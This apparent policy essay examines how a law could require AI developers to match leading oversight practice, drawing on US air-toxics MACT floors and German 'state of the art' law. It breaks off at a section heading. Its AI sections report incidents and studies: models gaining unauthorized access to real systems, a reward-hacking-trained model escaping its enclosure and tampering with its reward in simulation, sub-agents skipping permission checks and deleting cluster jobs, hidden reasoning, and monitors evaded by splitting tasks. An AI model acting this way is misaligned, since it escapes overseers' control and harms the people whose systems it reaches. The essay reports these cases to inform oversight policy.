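# Setting a legal benchmark for AI oversight from what leading developers do

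## What a best-available standard is, and what it would cover in AI

A best-available standard is a legal duty based on the best existing methods or results rather than on a level of risk chosen by a legislature. Regulators already use such standards for factory emissions and the energy use of appliances. For artificial intelligence, a law could require every developer to oversee its systems as well as the best developers already do. Oversight here means the methods a developer uses to check and correct what an AI system does, in training and in use.

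Suppose two companies do much of their internal work with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own by writing code, running programs and calling other services. One company uses an automated monitor to check nearly everything its agents do, while the other checks a small sample afterward. Neither has had a serious accident. What may the law require of the second company?

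Gaps of this size exist, even inside a single company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a personal security site, lists the monitoring rates from that report. One monitor covered every output in which a model reasoned at length inside the common agent programs. Another covered a quarter of the consequential actions by coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools, and 0.02% of the rest. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

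### Three ways to write the duty

A legislature could set a level of risk that the second company must stay under. Safety engineers in older fields work this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives as an example the safety goal that no single failure shall cause loss of life. The company then has to show that it meets the goal, often through a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under this duty, the second company might owe no extra monitoring. If its agents work in a sealed environment and can reach nothing of value, a small sample may be enough. The duty targets harm directly and lets the company choose how to prevent it, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there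 has to be a way to measure it.

A statute could instead name the method, for example by requiring companies to run a monitor over every action an agent takes with a tool and to keep the records for a year. An inspector can quickly check compliance with such a rule. But methods become outdated, and a company can comply even if its monitor is useless.

Under a best-available standard, the law requires other companies to match what the best performers achieve. US law takes this approach to large sources of hazardous air pollutants, under the name maximum achievable control technology (MACT). If the leading AI developers catch nine in ten simulated attacks by their own agents, other developers must also catch nine in ten, but they can choose how.

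This last approach is most appealing where nobody can defend a number for acceptable risk, as is now the case in AI, and a legislature that wrote a probability into a statute would be guessing. Ziosi and colleagues find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable systems. One cause, which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had earlier pointed to in *Frontier AI Regulation*, is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably, both during development and after release. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not fix a number either. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission), each company that signs describes and justifies its own criteria for accepting a risk.

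What the leaders do, by contrast, is a fact that a regulator can look up. It also answers the complaint that the duty is impossible, since someone is already performing it, and it gives some idea of the price. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors. A rival who calls that unaffordable has to explain why OpenAI can afford it. (There may be a good explanation, such as a smaller budget, but the burden has moved.)

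One objection to a best-available standard is that the best available practice may be poor. In the summer of 2026 Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards in security tests, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic later wrote in an assessment of the incidents that its auditing before release had not warned it of such severe misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Ziosi and colleagues write that the safety practices now emerging among AI developers may undermine established risk management. A law that copied those practices would give weak methods official standing, and a company that followed them could say after an accident that it had done all the law required.

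This objection seems right, though limited in scope. A best-available standard brings lagging developers up to the level of the leading ones, but on its own it does nothing where the leaders' practices fall short of what safety requires.

The standard can also be too strict, burdening a company whose systems pose little danger. The EU code addresses this with an exemption based on risk. Under its recitals, signatories will often need "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company is therefore exempt from the best-available duty only if it can prove that its method rules out the risk, which is very hard to do.

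### The methods a benchmark could cover

In 2023, a standard based on leading developers' practices would have had little to draw on. Anderljung and colleagues listed "adopting state-of-the-art alignment techniques" among possible duties for developers of the most capable models, but described such practices as nascent. Alignment means making a system behave as its developer intends. Leading developers have since disclosed much more about what they do.

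Oversight begins in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program, or a second AI model trained to predict good scores (a reward model), and AI tools may help the human graders. The human feedback operation alone can be very large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026.

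Grading fails when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. To see what happens without such checks, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its enclosure and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. Although the experiment is a simulation by an interested party, it is fairly direct evidence that the quality of grading matters and that a benchmark should cover it. Automated monitors are not enough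 on their own, because Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' correct warnings as false alarms.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a human or automated monitor can read that text for signs of bad intent. This takes few resources and is often informative, but it depends on the developer not rewarding or punishing the model for what it writes there, because a model trained that way may learn to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid such training but found that it had accidentally done it in a fraction of its runs. A legal benchmark would therefore have to cover both the monitoring and the precautions that keep the written text true to the model's actual reasoning.

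Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that a neural network produces at each step of its output. Researchers can train simple detectors to recognise patterns in this activity. OpenAI runs such detectors on every token (a word or piece of a word) that a monitored model produces, and sends suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. Anthropic describes inspecting a model's internal state after an incident to learn whether the model internally represented the systems it was attacking as real.

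The opening example relies on monitoring actions, and the timing of that monitoring matters as much as its extent. Offline monitoring reviews what an agent has already done, while real-time monitoring can stop it. Anthropic has built a classifier for its test environments that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags something worrying. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

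Gaps in monitoring coverage can leave a company unable to establish why an agent caused damage. Anthropic's risk report, as ai.rud.is retells it, describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored automatically. An agent working for this employee started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The company learned of the incident from the deletion. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

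Outside evaluators do some of this work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a nonpublic document from the company that included an internal review and some results of internal monitoring. Outsiders also find things that insiders miss. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 122 times on several models in July 2026, and according to ai.rud.is, ten of those runs led to unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. The Institute had switched off the usual safeguards and given the models internet access, so the rate does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

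### Four choices that fix the standard

A law that tells the second company to "match the best" leaves nearly everything undecided. Its drafters must make four choices, which the following sections use to compare each legal regime.

The drafter of a best-available standard must decide whose practice counts. The reference group might be every developer, only frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), or only developers within the country's jurisdiction. The drafter must also decide which part of a company's work to consider. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run with tools. A benchmark drawn from those closely watched runs would be much stricter than one drawn from the company as a whole. A regulator working from public documents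 would overrate Anthropic's monitoring, because the company describes specific weaknesses in that monitoring only in an unredacted version of its risk report.

A regulator would need to decide how to measure which oversight is best. Coverage is the easiest thing to count, but a high overall figure can hide a gap where monitoring is most needed. According to ai.rud.is, the security incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all arose in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. A regulator could instead plant simulated attacks in the records and count how many the monitors catch. This is a better measure, provided that the simulated attacks resemble real ones. Scores on tests of the model's own behaviour have a similar weakness. In one such test, Petri, an AI system probes a model for misconduct, and Anthropic calls evaluations of this type "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Counting actual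 incidents is probably the worst of these options, since a company that does little monitoring will find few of its incidents.

A best-available standard could be set by the single best result or by an average. Suppose five developers take the same test and catch 95, 90, 70, 60 and 40 out of 100 simulated attacks. If the single best result sets the standard, four companies fall short of 95. Averaging the best two lowers the standard to 92.5, which the same four still miss. Averaging all five lowers it to 71, so the second-placed company would no longer need to improve but three others would. The single best result is the most demanding standard but also the least reliable, because it may depend on luck or on a feature of one company's systems that others cannot reproduce.

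A regulator can recompute the standard's level on fixed dates, after some event, or continuously. It must also decide what happens if the leader gets worse. If the top company in the example slips from 95 to 80, the single best result becomes 90, and the standard falls with it. The law can prevent this with a ratchet, a rule that raises the level when leaders improve and never lowers it.

A benchmark is hard to time in AI because leading practice changes quickly, but even leading companies need time to adapt. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. By the end of August, it was blocking escape attempts in real time, and OpenAI had begun requiring monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. A benchmark computed in June would have been out of date by September.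 But OpenAI was still adapting in mid-August, with a significant number of workloads paused until it could move them to its new security controls.

### A very small group

Industrial regulators can often compare many similar plants, but frontier AI has only a handful of companies. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter say they wrote it assuming that "only about 5-15 providers" would fall under its obligations.

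With so few developers, an average of the best performers differs little from the single best. The best tenth of 15 developers is one and a half companies, whereas the best tenth of 200 factories is 20, and no single owner has much influence on their average. A leading developer that improves its oversight therefore raises its own legal duty almost one for one. Publishing the average of two leaders' results would also compromise confidentiality, because each could use its own result to calculate the other's.

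But a regulator can examine every company closely, without having to rely on samples or self-reported forms. The chairs supported a proposal to enlarge the safety unit of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, to 100 staff. That would be more than six people for each provider, even if the number of providers were at the top of the assumed range.

The group may not stay small, though. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to keep the obligations on the most advanced models. A larger group would give a best-available standard more companies to compare, but most of the newcomers would be followers,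 so an average across the whole group would move away from what the leaders do. A drafter who expects such growth would have to define the companies that must comply separately from those whose practice sets the standard.

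## The US air-toxics floor, computed from the best-performing plants

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act uses an arithmetic formula to set a best-available standard for hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene, mercury compounds and chromium compounds, which can cause cancer or other serious illness. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finds out what the cleanest plants in an industry achieve, averages their results, and requires every other plant to do at least as well as that average. The D.C. Circuit (2024) described the aim as making plants "at least as clean as their peers". That court, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviews EPA's national rules, and industry and environmental groups have litigated nearly every term of the formula there.

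Congress adopted the formula in 1990 because the earlier risk-based law had produced few standards. From 1970, EPA had to set each limit according to the danger to health, with "an ample margin of safety". Over the next twenty years the agency listed only eight pollutants as hazardous and set standards for seven of them, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2016). The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Development of Maximum Achievable Control Technology Standards*, based on an audit in 1994 and 1995, attributes this to EPA's inability to define a safe level of exposure to a substance that causes cancer, which left it hardly able to issue regulations at all. Legislators who cannot defend a number for acceptable AI risk would face much the same problem.

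In 1990 Congress itself listed nearly 200 pollutants and told EPA to start from what plants already achieved. EPA then set standards faster than before, but still slowly. By March 1995 it had issued nine standards covering 20 categories of industry, though standards for 45 categories had been due four months earlier.

### From an industry to a limit

EPA first sorts plants into categories, and its July 1992 list had 174. The strict formula applies to major sources, which *Title 42* of the U.S. Code defines as sites that emit, or could emit, at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several together. For smaller sites, EPA may require only "generally available" controls, a weaker test under which it considers cost and the technical ability of small firms from the start. EPA may also divide a category by class, type or size of plant, and each subcategory then has its own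 limit.

A plant outside every category does not have to meet the standard. The statute required EPA to create a separate category for research facilities, but the Inspector General's auditors found that it had not. Five of the first nine standards explicitly exempted research sites, and the other four did not mention them. Some of these sites were full-scale production plants that made large quantities of goods for sale as test products. The auditors worried that companies could claim research status to avoid the rules.

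Next, EPA collects emissions data, mostly through questionnaires, though it can legally require plants to measure and report their emissions. Its choice of plants can change the result. In categories of 30 or more plants, the 12 percent in the formula is a share of those "for which the Administrator has emissions information", so surveying only the cleanest companies produces a stricter floor than surveying the whole industry. EPA sent its first questionnaire for petroleum refineries only to large companies, because they had the most advanced equipment. Small refiners objected, and EPA had to send a second questionnaire, which delayed the rule. Leaving plants out can also make a rule unlawful. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit struck down the limits for every group of large boilers whose limits would have changed if EPA had considered all the boilers in the group. EPA (2016) then asked the court to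 leave the limits in force while the agency corrected them.

Once EPA has the data, it ranks the plants and averages the emissions of the best-performing 12 percent. This average is the floor, the least strict limit that EPA may legally set for existing plants.

Suppose an industry has 40 plants. The best-performing 12 percent would be 4.8 plants, rounded here to five. Those five emit 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 units of a pollutant for each ton they produce. Their average is 4, so the floor for existing plants is 4 units per ton, before any allowance for day-to-day variation. Only four of the 40 plants already meet it. The fifth plant has to halve its emissions per ton even though it is among the best performers.

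An EPA official told the auditors that the Senate had wanted a cutoff at the best 10 percent and the House at the best 15, that they compromised on 12, and that the word "average" was an unexpected last-minute addition. Without that word, the law could have meant that every plant must match the lowest-ranked plant in the top 12 percent. In the example that plant emits 8 units, so averaging makes the floor twice as strict. EPA's lawyers concluded that Congress had intended the stricter reading.

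But the statute does not define "average", and EPA has read the word to allow the mean, the median (the middle value) or the mode (the most common value). In the example the mean is 4, while the median and the mode are both 3, which is stricter. The median can also be more lenient. If a category has five plants and only two have pollution controls, the median plant has no controls and the floor requires nothing. EPA staff called this a "negative" floor and expected to see it more often as they moved on to smaller industries.

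In categories with fewer than 30 plants, EPA instead averages the best five. The 12 percent rule would draw on about four plants in an industry of 30, but the floor in an industry of 29 comes from five. That share rises quickly as industries get smaller. The best five were 38% of the 13 US plants that made baker's yeast, which were owned by about six companies. In an industry of only five plants, the floor is the average of all of them, so even the worst performers help set the standard they must meet.

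New plants face a stricter floor, set at the level achieved in practice by the single best-controlled similar source. In the example of 40 plants, that level is 2. A plant counts as new if its construction begins after EPA first proposes the standard. The stricter floor makes sense because builders can design a new plant around the best controls instead of fitting them to an existing plant.

After computing the floor, EPA considers whether plants could reduce emissions further, weighing cost, energy use and any health or environmental effects other than air quality. If cheap equipment would bring every plant in the example down to 3 units, EPA may set the limit at 3. But it may not set the limit at 5, even if reaching 4 is very expensive, because it cannot consider cost when computing the floor.

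The result is normally a numerical limit, and each company chooses its own way to meet it. This helps leading companies protect their methods, because EPA needs their emissions data but often doesn't need their engineering secrets. The statute also bars measures that would compromise patents, trade secrets or confidential business information. Still, while EPA was writing the yeast standard jointly with two states, one company worried that its confidential information might reach a competitor in one of them.

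### Plants that have only just taken the lead

The formula excludes some of the best plants. In categories of 30 or more plants, EPA must leave out any that only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate, a strict benchmark defined elsewhere in the Act. "Recently" means within 18 months before EPA proposes the standard or within 30 months before it issues the final version, whichever is later.

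Suppose the plant that emits 2 units installed its equipment a year before the proposal and meets the benchmark. EPA drops it from the ranking. Twelve percent of the remaining 39 plants is 4.68, again rounded to five, so the next-cleanest plant joins the top five. If that plant emits 9 units, the five now emit 3, 3, 4, 8 and 9, and the floor loosens from 4 to 5.4 units.

An owner with several plants can therefore try out the best available equipment at one of them without immediately tightening the limit for the others, which weakens an obvious reason to hold back an improvement. But the exclusion covers only plants that reach the strict benchmark. A plant that has just improved from poor to fairly good stays in the ranking.

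But the exclusion applies only to existing plants in large categories. The rule for new plants has no such exception, so anyone building a plant in the example must still match the new leader's 2 units. Categories with fewer than 30 plants have no exception either, even though a single company has the most influence on the average in small industries. A group as small as the frontier AI developers would fall under the rule for small categories. Suppose the best five plants in a category of 20 emit 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, and the plant at 8 installs new equipment before the ranking and falls to 1. The floor for existing plants drops at once from 4 to 2.6, and the floor for new plants drops from 2 to 1.

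### Equipment or results

EPA at first judged "best performing" largely by equipment. It identified the control technology that the median plant in the best 12 percent used, then set the floor at the emissions of the worst of all the plants with that technology. In the example of 40 plants, suppose the median plant of the best five uses a fabric filter, and the dirtiest plant with a fabric filter emits 15 units. EPA's method would have set the floor at 15, although the best five average 4.

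EPA defended the method by arguing that every plant with the right equipment should be able to comply. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001), a case about plants that burn hazardous waste. The statute requires EPA to base the floor on what the best plants have "achieved", and the court held that the agency could not instead base it on what all plants using the technology could achieve.

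A few months earlier, in *National Lime Association v. EPA* (2000), the same court had held that EPA must set a limit for every listed pollutant. EPA had set no floor for some of the listed pollutants that cement plants emitted, because the plants used no equipment to control them. But some plants emit less than others even without controls, and their lower emissions count as an achievement whether or not anyone intended them.

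In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit threw out all of EPA's standards for kilns that fire bricks and ceramics. More than 500 brick kilns were operating in the United States. Most of the large ones with controls used a dry-lime device, while a few used other devices that cleaned better. EPA first proposed a floor based on the better devices. Manufacturers replied that many kilns could not install them, because some lacked the sewer access that one device needed and others would lose production. EPA then removed the kilns with better devices from its ranking and based the floor on the dry-lime device. The judges saw this as the argument from *Cement Kiln* in a new form, since EPA had redefined "best performing" to mean a level that every kiln could reach.

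The harder question in that case was whether the floor should reflect the advantage of having clean clay nearby. Kilns emit less if the local clay contains fewer harmful substances, and hauling clay over long distances is impractical. EPA argued that the "happenstance" of being near clean clay was no achievement. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, following *National Lime*. Its position has some merit, because people who live near a kiln breathe the same air whether the owner was skilful or lucky, and a regulator who had to separate skill from luck would face constant disputes. But a floor that reflects luck can require emission levels that some kilns cannot reach with any amount of effort.

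Judge Williams took up this problem in a separate opinion in the brick case. Congress seems to have assumed that a standard based on what is achievable would always be stricter than one based on what plants have already achieved. But for a kiln with the wrong clay, the minimum is stricter than the level EPA would choose after weighing cost. His solution was for EPA to group plants with comparable conditions into subcategories, which would make the comparison fair.

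The floor also becomes easier to meet. If the 40 plants in the example are divided into two groups of 20, and the best five in the dirtier group emit 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12 units, that group's floor is 11 instead of 4. Enough further division would put each plant in a group of its own. Williams accepted that the power to divide plants is limited by at least "the usual ideas of reasonableness", but that is a loose limit for such a powerful choice. After these rulings, a company that dislikes its floor has little to gain from arguing that the floor is too expensive, and does better to argue that it belongs in a different group.

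EPA also tried to require clean-burning fuels in ceramics kilns instead of setting a numerical emissions limit. The statute allows this only if measuring emissions is impracticable, but EPA had shown only that it lacked data. The kilns already used these fuels, so the rule would not have reduced emissions.

### Allowing for variability

A plant's emissions vary daily, but its owner must meet the limit every day and under all operating conditions. If EPA set the limit at the average of a few tests, even the cleanest plants would regularly exceed it. The court has therefore let the agency estimate how the best plant performs "under the worst reasonably foreseeable circumstances", a phrase from a 1999 ruling on incinerators.

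The dispute is over how to estimate the best plant's emissions on its bad days. EPA also used its equipment-based method for this, treating the worst plant with a given device as a guide. In the brick case, the D.C. Circuit found no evidence to support this approach. Large differences in emissions between kilns with the same device do not show that any one kiln's emissions vary as much. Three years earlier, the court had accepted a similar estimate for another industry because EPA had data linking the differences between plants to the variation within a single plant.

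A regulator can instead estimate the variation statistically from a plant's own tests. One textbook tool is the prediction limit, a level that the next test should stay under with a chosen probability:

limit = average + *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tests, *s* is the standard deviation of their results (how widely they scatter), and *t* is a multiplier from statistical tables that is larger when there are fewer tests. This method can make the limit for new plants laxer than the limit for existing ones.

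Return to the 40 plants, and suppose each of the best five has three tests. The cleanest plant's tests show 0.5, 2 and 3.5 units. The other four average 3, 3, 4 and 8, and each has one test at its average, one a unit above and one a unit below. For a probability of 99%, the calculation gives:

| Limit | Tests | Average | *s* | *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plants (cleanest plant only) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 6.96 | 14.1 |
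| Existing plants (best five together) | 15 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.62 | 10.4 |

A new plant may now emit more than an old one, even though the plant that sets the standard for new plants emits half as much as the average of the five. This conflicts with the statute, because Congress expected standards for new plants to be at least as strict as those for old ones. The main cause is that the cleanest plant has too few test results. With 30 tests and the same spread, its limit would be about 5.8.

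The problem gets worse as the reference group shrinks, because a standard drawn from a single leader depends only on that leader's test results. The leader also has little reason to pay for more tests if they would tighten the limit on the next plant it builds. A drafter who allows for variability should therefore require enough tests from the plants that set the standard. It would also be sensible to rule out a laxer limit for new plants than for existing ones.

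### Ranking each pollutant separately

Most plants emit several pollutants, and EPA ranks plants anew for each one. The D.C. Circuit (2018) describes the floor as something the agency sets "with respect to each pollutant". The plants that lead on mercury may be different from those that lead on acid gases. An invented industry with three plants shows what can follow:

| Plant | Mercury | Acid gas |
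|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

The floor for a new plant is 1 unit of mercury, taken from plant A, and 1 unit of acid gas, taken from plant B. No plant in the industry meets both limits. A builder can install the equipment that removes each pollutant if the two systems work as well together as they do separately, but if one interferes with the other, the law may require a combination of limits that no plant has ever met.

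Owners of medical-waste incinerators raised this objection in *Medical Waste Institute & Energy Recovery Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2011). Incinerators fall under a neighbouring section of the Act, which uses almost the same formula (D.C. Circuit, 2013). According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the owners complained that EPA had based its floors on a hypothetical "super unit". The court did not rule on the objection because the owners had raised it too late.

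The objection has force, because the best argument for a best-available standard is that somebody already meets it, and combining records from different plants loses that advantage. But ranking each plant on its overall performance would require EPA to decide how much acid gas is as harmful as a given amount of mercury. Plant C has the lowest total, at 8 units, but that makes it the best performer only if a unit of each pollutant does the same harm. A plant could also lead the overall ranking while doing badly on the most dangerous pollutant. A possible compromise would be to keep the separate rankings, test the combined limits against real plants, and relax a limit only where the equipment for meeting it interferes with meeting another. The floor rule as Congress wrote it does not provide for this.

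### The eight-year review

EPA must review its standards at least every eight years and revise them "as necessary", taking account of "developments in practices, processes, and control technologies". It also reviews each standard once for the danger that remains after plants have complied. EPA generally accepts a lifetime cancer risk of up to 100 in a million for the most exposed person. If the risk is higher, the agency has to tighten the limit regardless of cost. Below that level, it still considers whether a further reduction is worthwhile. Through this risk review, EPA can identify an industry in which even the best plants are dangerous, so Congress did not rely on the leaders alone to decide what is safe.

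Environmental groups have argued that the eight-year review requires EPA to compute the floor again from the latest data, which would keep the standard tied to the current best performers. Judge Silberman (2008), writing for the court in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected this argument. The case concerned 238 facilities that made or used synthetic organic chemicals, and EPA had found no significant developments since its first standard in 1994. Silberman wrote that the words "review, and revise as necessary" could not reasonably oblige the agency to "start from scratch". He added that even if they did, the groups had not named any new technology that EPA had missed.

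Since EPA had left the chemical standard unchanged, the groups could still argue that it had to compute a new floor whenever it did revise a standard. They made that argument in *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), a D.C. Circuit case about plants that recover lead from old batteries and other scrap. The judges called the argument "far better developed" than in 2008 but held that the earlier decision bound them. They also allowed EPA to consider cost in its review, because the ban on considering cost applies only to the floor.

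The review can still lead to much stricter limits. In the lead-smelter case, EPA cut permitted emissions by 90%, from 2.0 to 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas, and ordered smelters to enclose the places where dust leaked out. But EPA did its technology and risk reviews together, and it had found an unacceptable risk at smelters without enclosures. The 90% cut is therefore weak evidence of what the technology review would achieve alone.

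RSR, a smelting company, asked the D.C. Circuit to make EPA impose standards on its competitors that were stricter than the new limits. The court dismissed these claims because the Clean Air Act does not protect a company's interest in burdening its rivals. A clean company that wants stricter standards can submit data and comments to EPA, but under this ruling it cannot sue the agency for setting its competitors' limits too loosely.

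The clearest example of the drawback of leaving the floor unchanged is the D.C. Circuit's *National Association for Surface Finishing v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015). More than a thousand US facilities emitted hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer, while putting shiny protective coatings on products from plumbing fixtures to airplane wings. EPA set its first standard in 1995 and proposed in 2010 to keep the limits the same. It then collected better data, including results from 301 plants, learned that plants were cleaner than it had thought, and tightened the limits in 2012.

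California already had stricter rules, which had led plants to install effective high-efficiency filters. EPA considered requiring similar controls nationwide but decided that the small reduction in emissions did not justify the cost, especially to small businesses. The environmental groups asked the court to order a new floor, which EPA would have had to set without considering cost. The judges acknowledged that a new floor would presumably be stricter than the old one. But they upheld EPA's decision, again because of the earlier rulings, so the law did not require other plants to match the best in the country.

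The legal basis for this is thin. The court decided the point in a single sentence in 2008, with the missing technology as a second reason, and has relied on that decision ever since. US Representative Henry Waxman's brief supporting the environmental groups in the chromium case argued that a revised standard must meet the same floor requirements as an original one. EPA (2013) had argued in its brief for the lead case that the review provision was ambiguous and that its reading was reasonable. The judges have left open whether EPA could recompute the floor if it wanted to. Congress has not settled the matter. A copy of the U.S. Code checked for updates on February 8, 2026 still has the 12 percent formula for existing plants and the best-source rule for new ones.

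A good practical argument supports the court's result, although the judges did not make it. Suppose EPA recomputed the floor for the 40 plants every eight years, and no plant ever did more than the law required. After the first round, the plant that emitted 8 units has come down to 4, so the best five emit 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the new floor is 3.2. The next two floors are 2.9 and 2.7, and later ones keep falling toward the 2 units of the cleanest plant. The floor tightens without any new technology, because each round lowers the emissions of the plants that make up the average. EPA may not consider the cost of any of these steps. If the cleanest plant emits less because it has good clay, the others will eventually face a limit that they cannot meet.

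The US standard rises only if EPA reviews it, finds a relevant development, and decides that the improvement is worth the cost. EPA has not always done these reviews on time. A late improvement may also never count toward the floor. If EPA left a plant out of the first ranking because it had only just taken the lead, the plant does not enter the floor eight years later, since EPA need not rank the plants again. Other regimes, in Japan and Europe, tie the standard more closely to the leaders' progress.

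## "State of the art" clauses in nuclear, data-protection and liability law

A legislature can also require the best available method by writing a phrase such as "state of the art" into a statute and leaving regulators and courts to decide what it requires in each case. Unlike a formula such as the US air-toxics floor, this approach does not require anyone to survey an industry or rank its members. The duty can also become stricter as methods improve, without a new law, but a company may not know exactly what it must do until an official or a judge decides.

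### Three levels in German law

The three main phrases of this kind in German statutes are, from weakest to strictest, the "generally accepted rules of technology", the "state of the art" and the "state of science and technology". BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion on the Swiss environment office's website, sorts clauses in Austrian, Swiss and EU law into the same three types and ranks them by how widespread a method must be before the law requires it. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a decision about a nuclear reactor, the German Federal Constitutional Court explained how the three differ.

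The generally accepted rules are what most practitioners in a trade consider correct. Prussia's legal code of 1794 already obliged builders to follow the accepted rules of their craft, according to DVGW, the German gas and water association. A regulator or judge can apply this phrase fairly easily by finding out what the majority thinks. But most practitioners take time to adopt a new method, so the legal duty lags behind what the best practitioners do.

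A method can qualify as "state of the art" before the profession has generally recognised it or confirmed it in practice. This removes much of the delay but makes the facts harder to establish, because a regulator can no longer just ask what most practitioners do. Someone has to judge whether the new method works, probably with the help of experts who disagree.

The "state of science and technology" standard also includes current research. Germany's Atomic Energy Act applied this standard to reactors and required "every necessary precaution" in the light of existing knowledge. This wording may require more than a best-available standard, since a precaution can be necessary even if no plant has installed it.

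Suppose ten AI developers run agents on their own computers. Eight review a sample of the agents' actions afterward, and two have a monitor that checks each action before it runs. A research group has recently shown that agents can get past such monitors by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. Under the "generally accepted rules" standard, sampling is enough. Under the "state of the art" standard, developers would probably need the real-time monitor, although only two have one. Under the "state of science and technology" standard, they would also have to address the newly discovered weakness, even if nobody has yet built a remedy.

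### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder at Kalkar. Fast breeders are reactors that produce plutonium as they run. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. A local court rejected his claim, but the appeals court for North Rhine-Westphalia thought the possible consequences so serious that parliament itself had to set more concrete criteria. According to an abstract of its ruling, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the appeals court believed the licensing provision violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law insofar as it allowed fast breeders. It referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

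The Constitutional Court upheld the provision. It agreed that only parliament could decide whether to permit nuclear power, because the decision affected citizens' freedom and living conditions so deeply. But parliament had made that decision when it passed the Act, which also set out the essential requirements for a licence. Parliament did not have to specify the safety precautions as well.

The judges then considered whether the wording was too vague. They held that how precise a law must be depends on its subject, and that technical safety keeps changing. A rigid safety standard, even if one could be written, would hinder technical development and leave people less well protected as knowledge advanced. The court called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" because it lets the protection of people near a reactor keep pace with expert knowledge. The judges accepted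 some legal uncertainty where parliament would otherwise have to adopt impractical rules or none at all.

The open wording gives regulators wide discretion. They may license a reactor even though nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty, and they decide how much of this residual risk is acceptable. But the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the worse the potential harm, the lower it must be. The court gave these decisions to the executive because the executive can reassess risks and adjust precautions more easily than parliament can.

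Ernst Benda, then president of the Constitutional Court, discussed the decision in a lecture printed in Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981). Citizens have no basic right to a life without risk, he said, but they can demand that the state minimise risk. The state's duty to do so includes improving safety measures that no longer match current knowledge.

Courts interpret the open terms in disputes. But the Constitutional Court refused to decide whether breeder technology would prove useful or harmful, because judges had no legal criteria for such a decision. That responsibility lay with parliament and the government. If new developments undermined parliament's original choice, parliament might have a constitutional duty to reconsider it.

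Kalkar is good evidence that an open clause can survive a constitutional challenge even where an accident could be catastrophic. It is weaker support for a statute that only requires AI developers to use the state of the art, because the German parliament had already decided that nuclear plants could operate and that each needed a licence. An AI law without comparable decisions would leave far more to regulators than the Atomic Energy Act did.

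### Weighing the state of the art against cost

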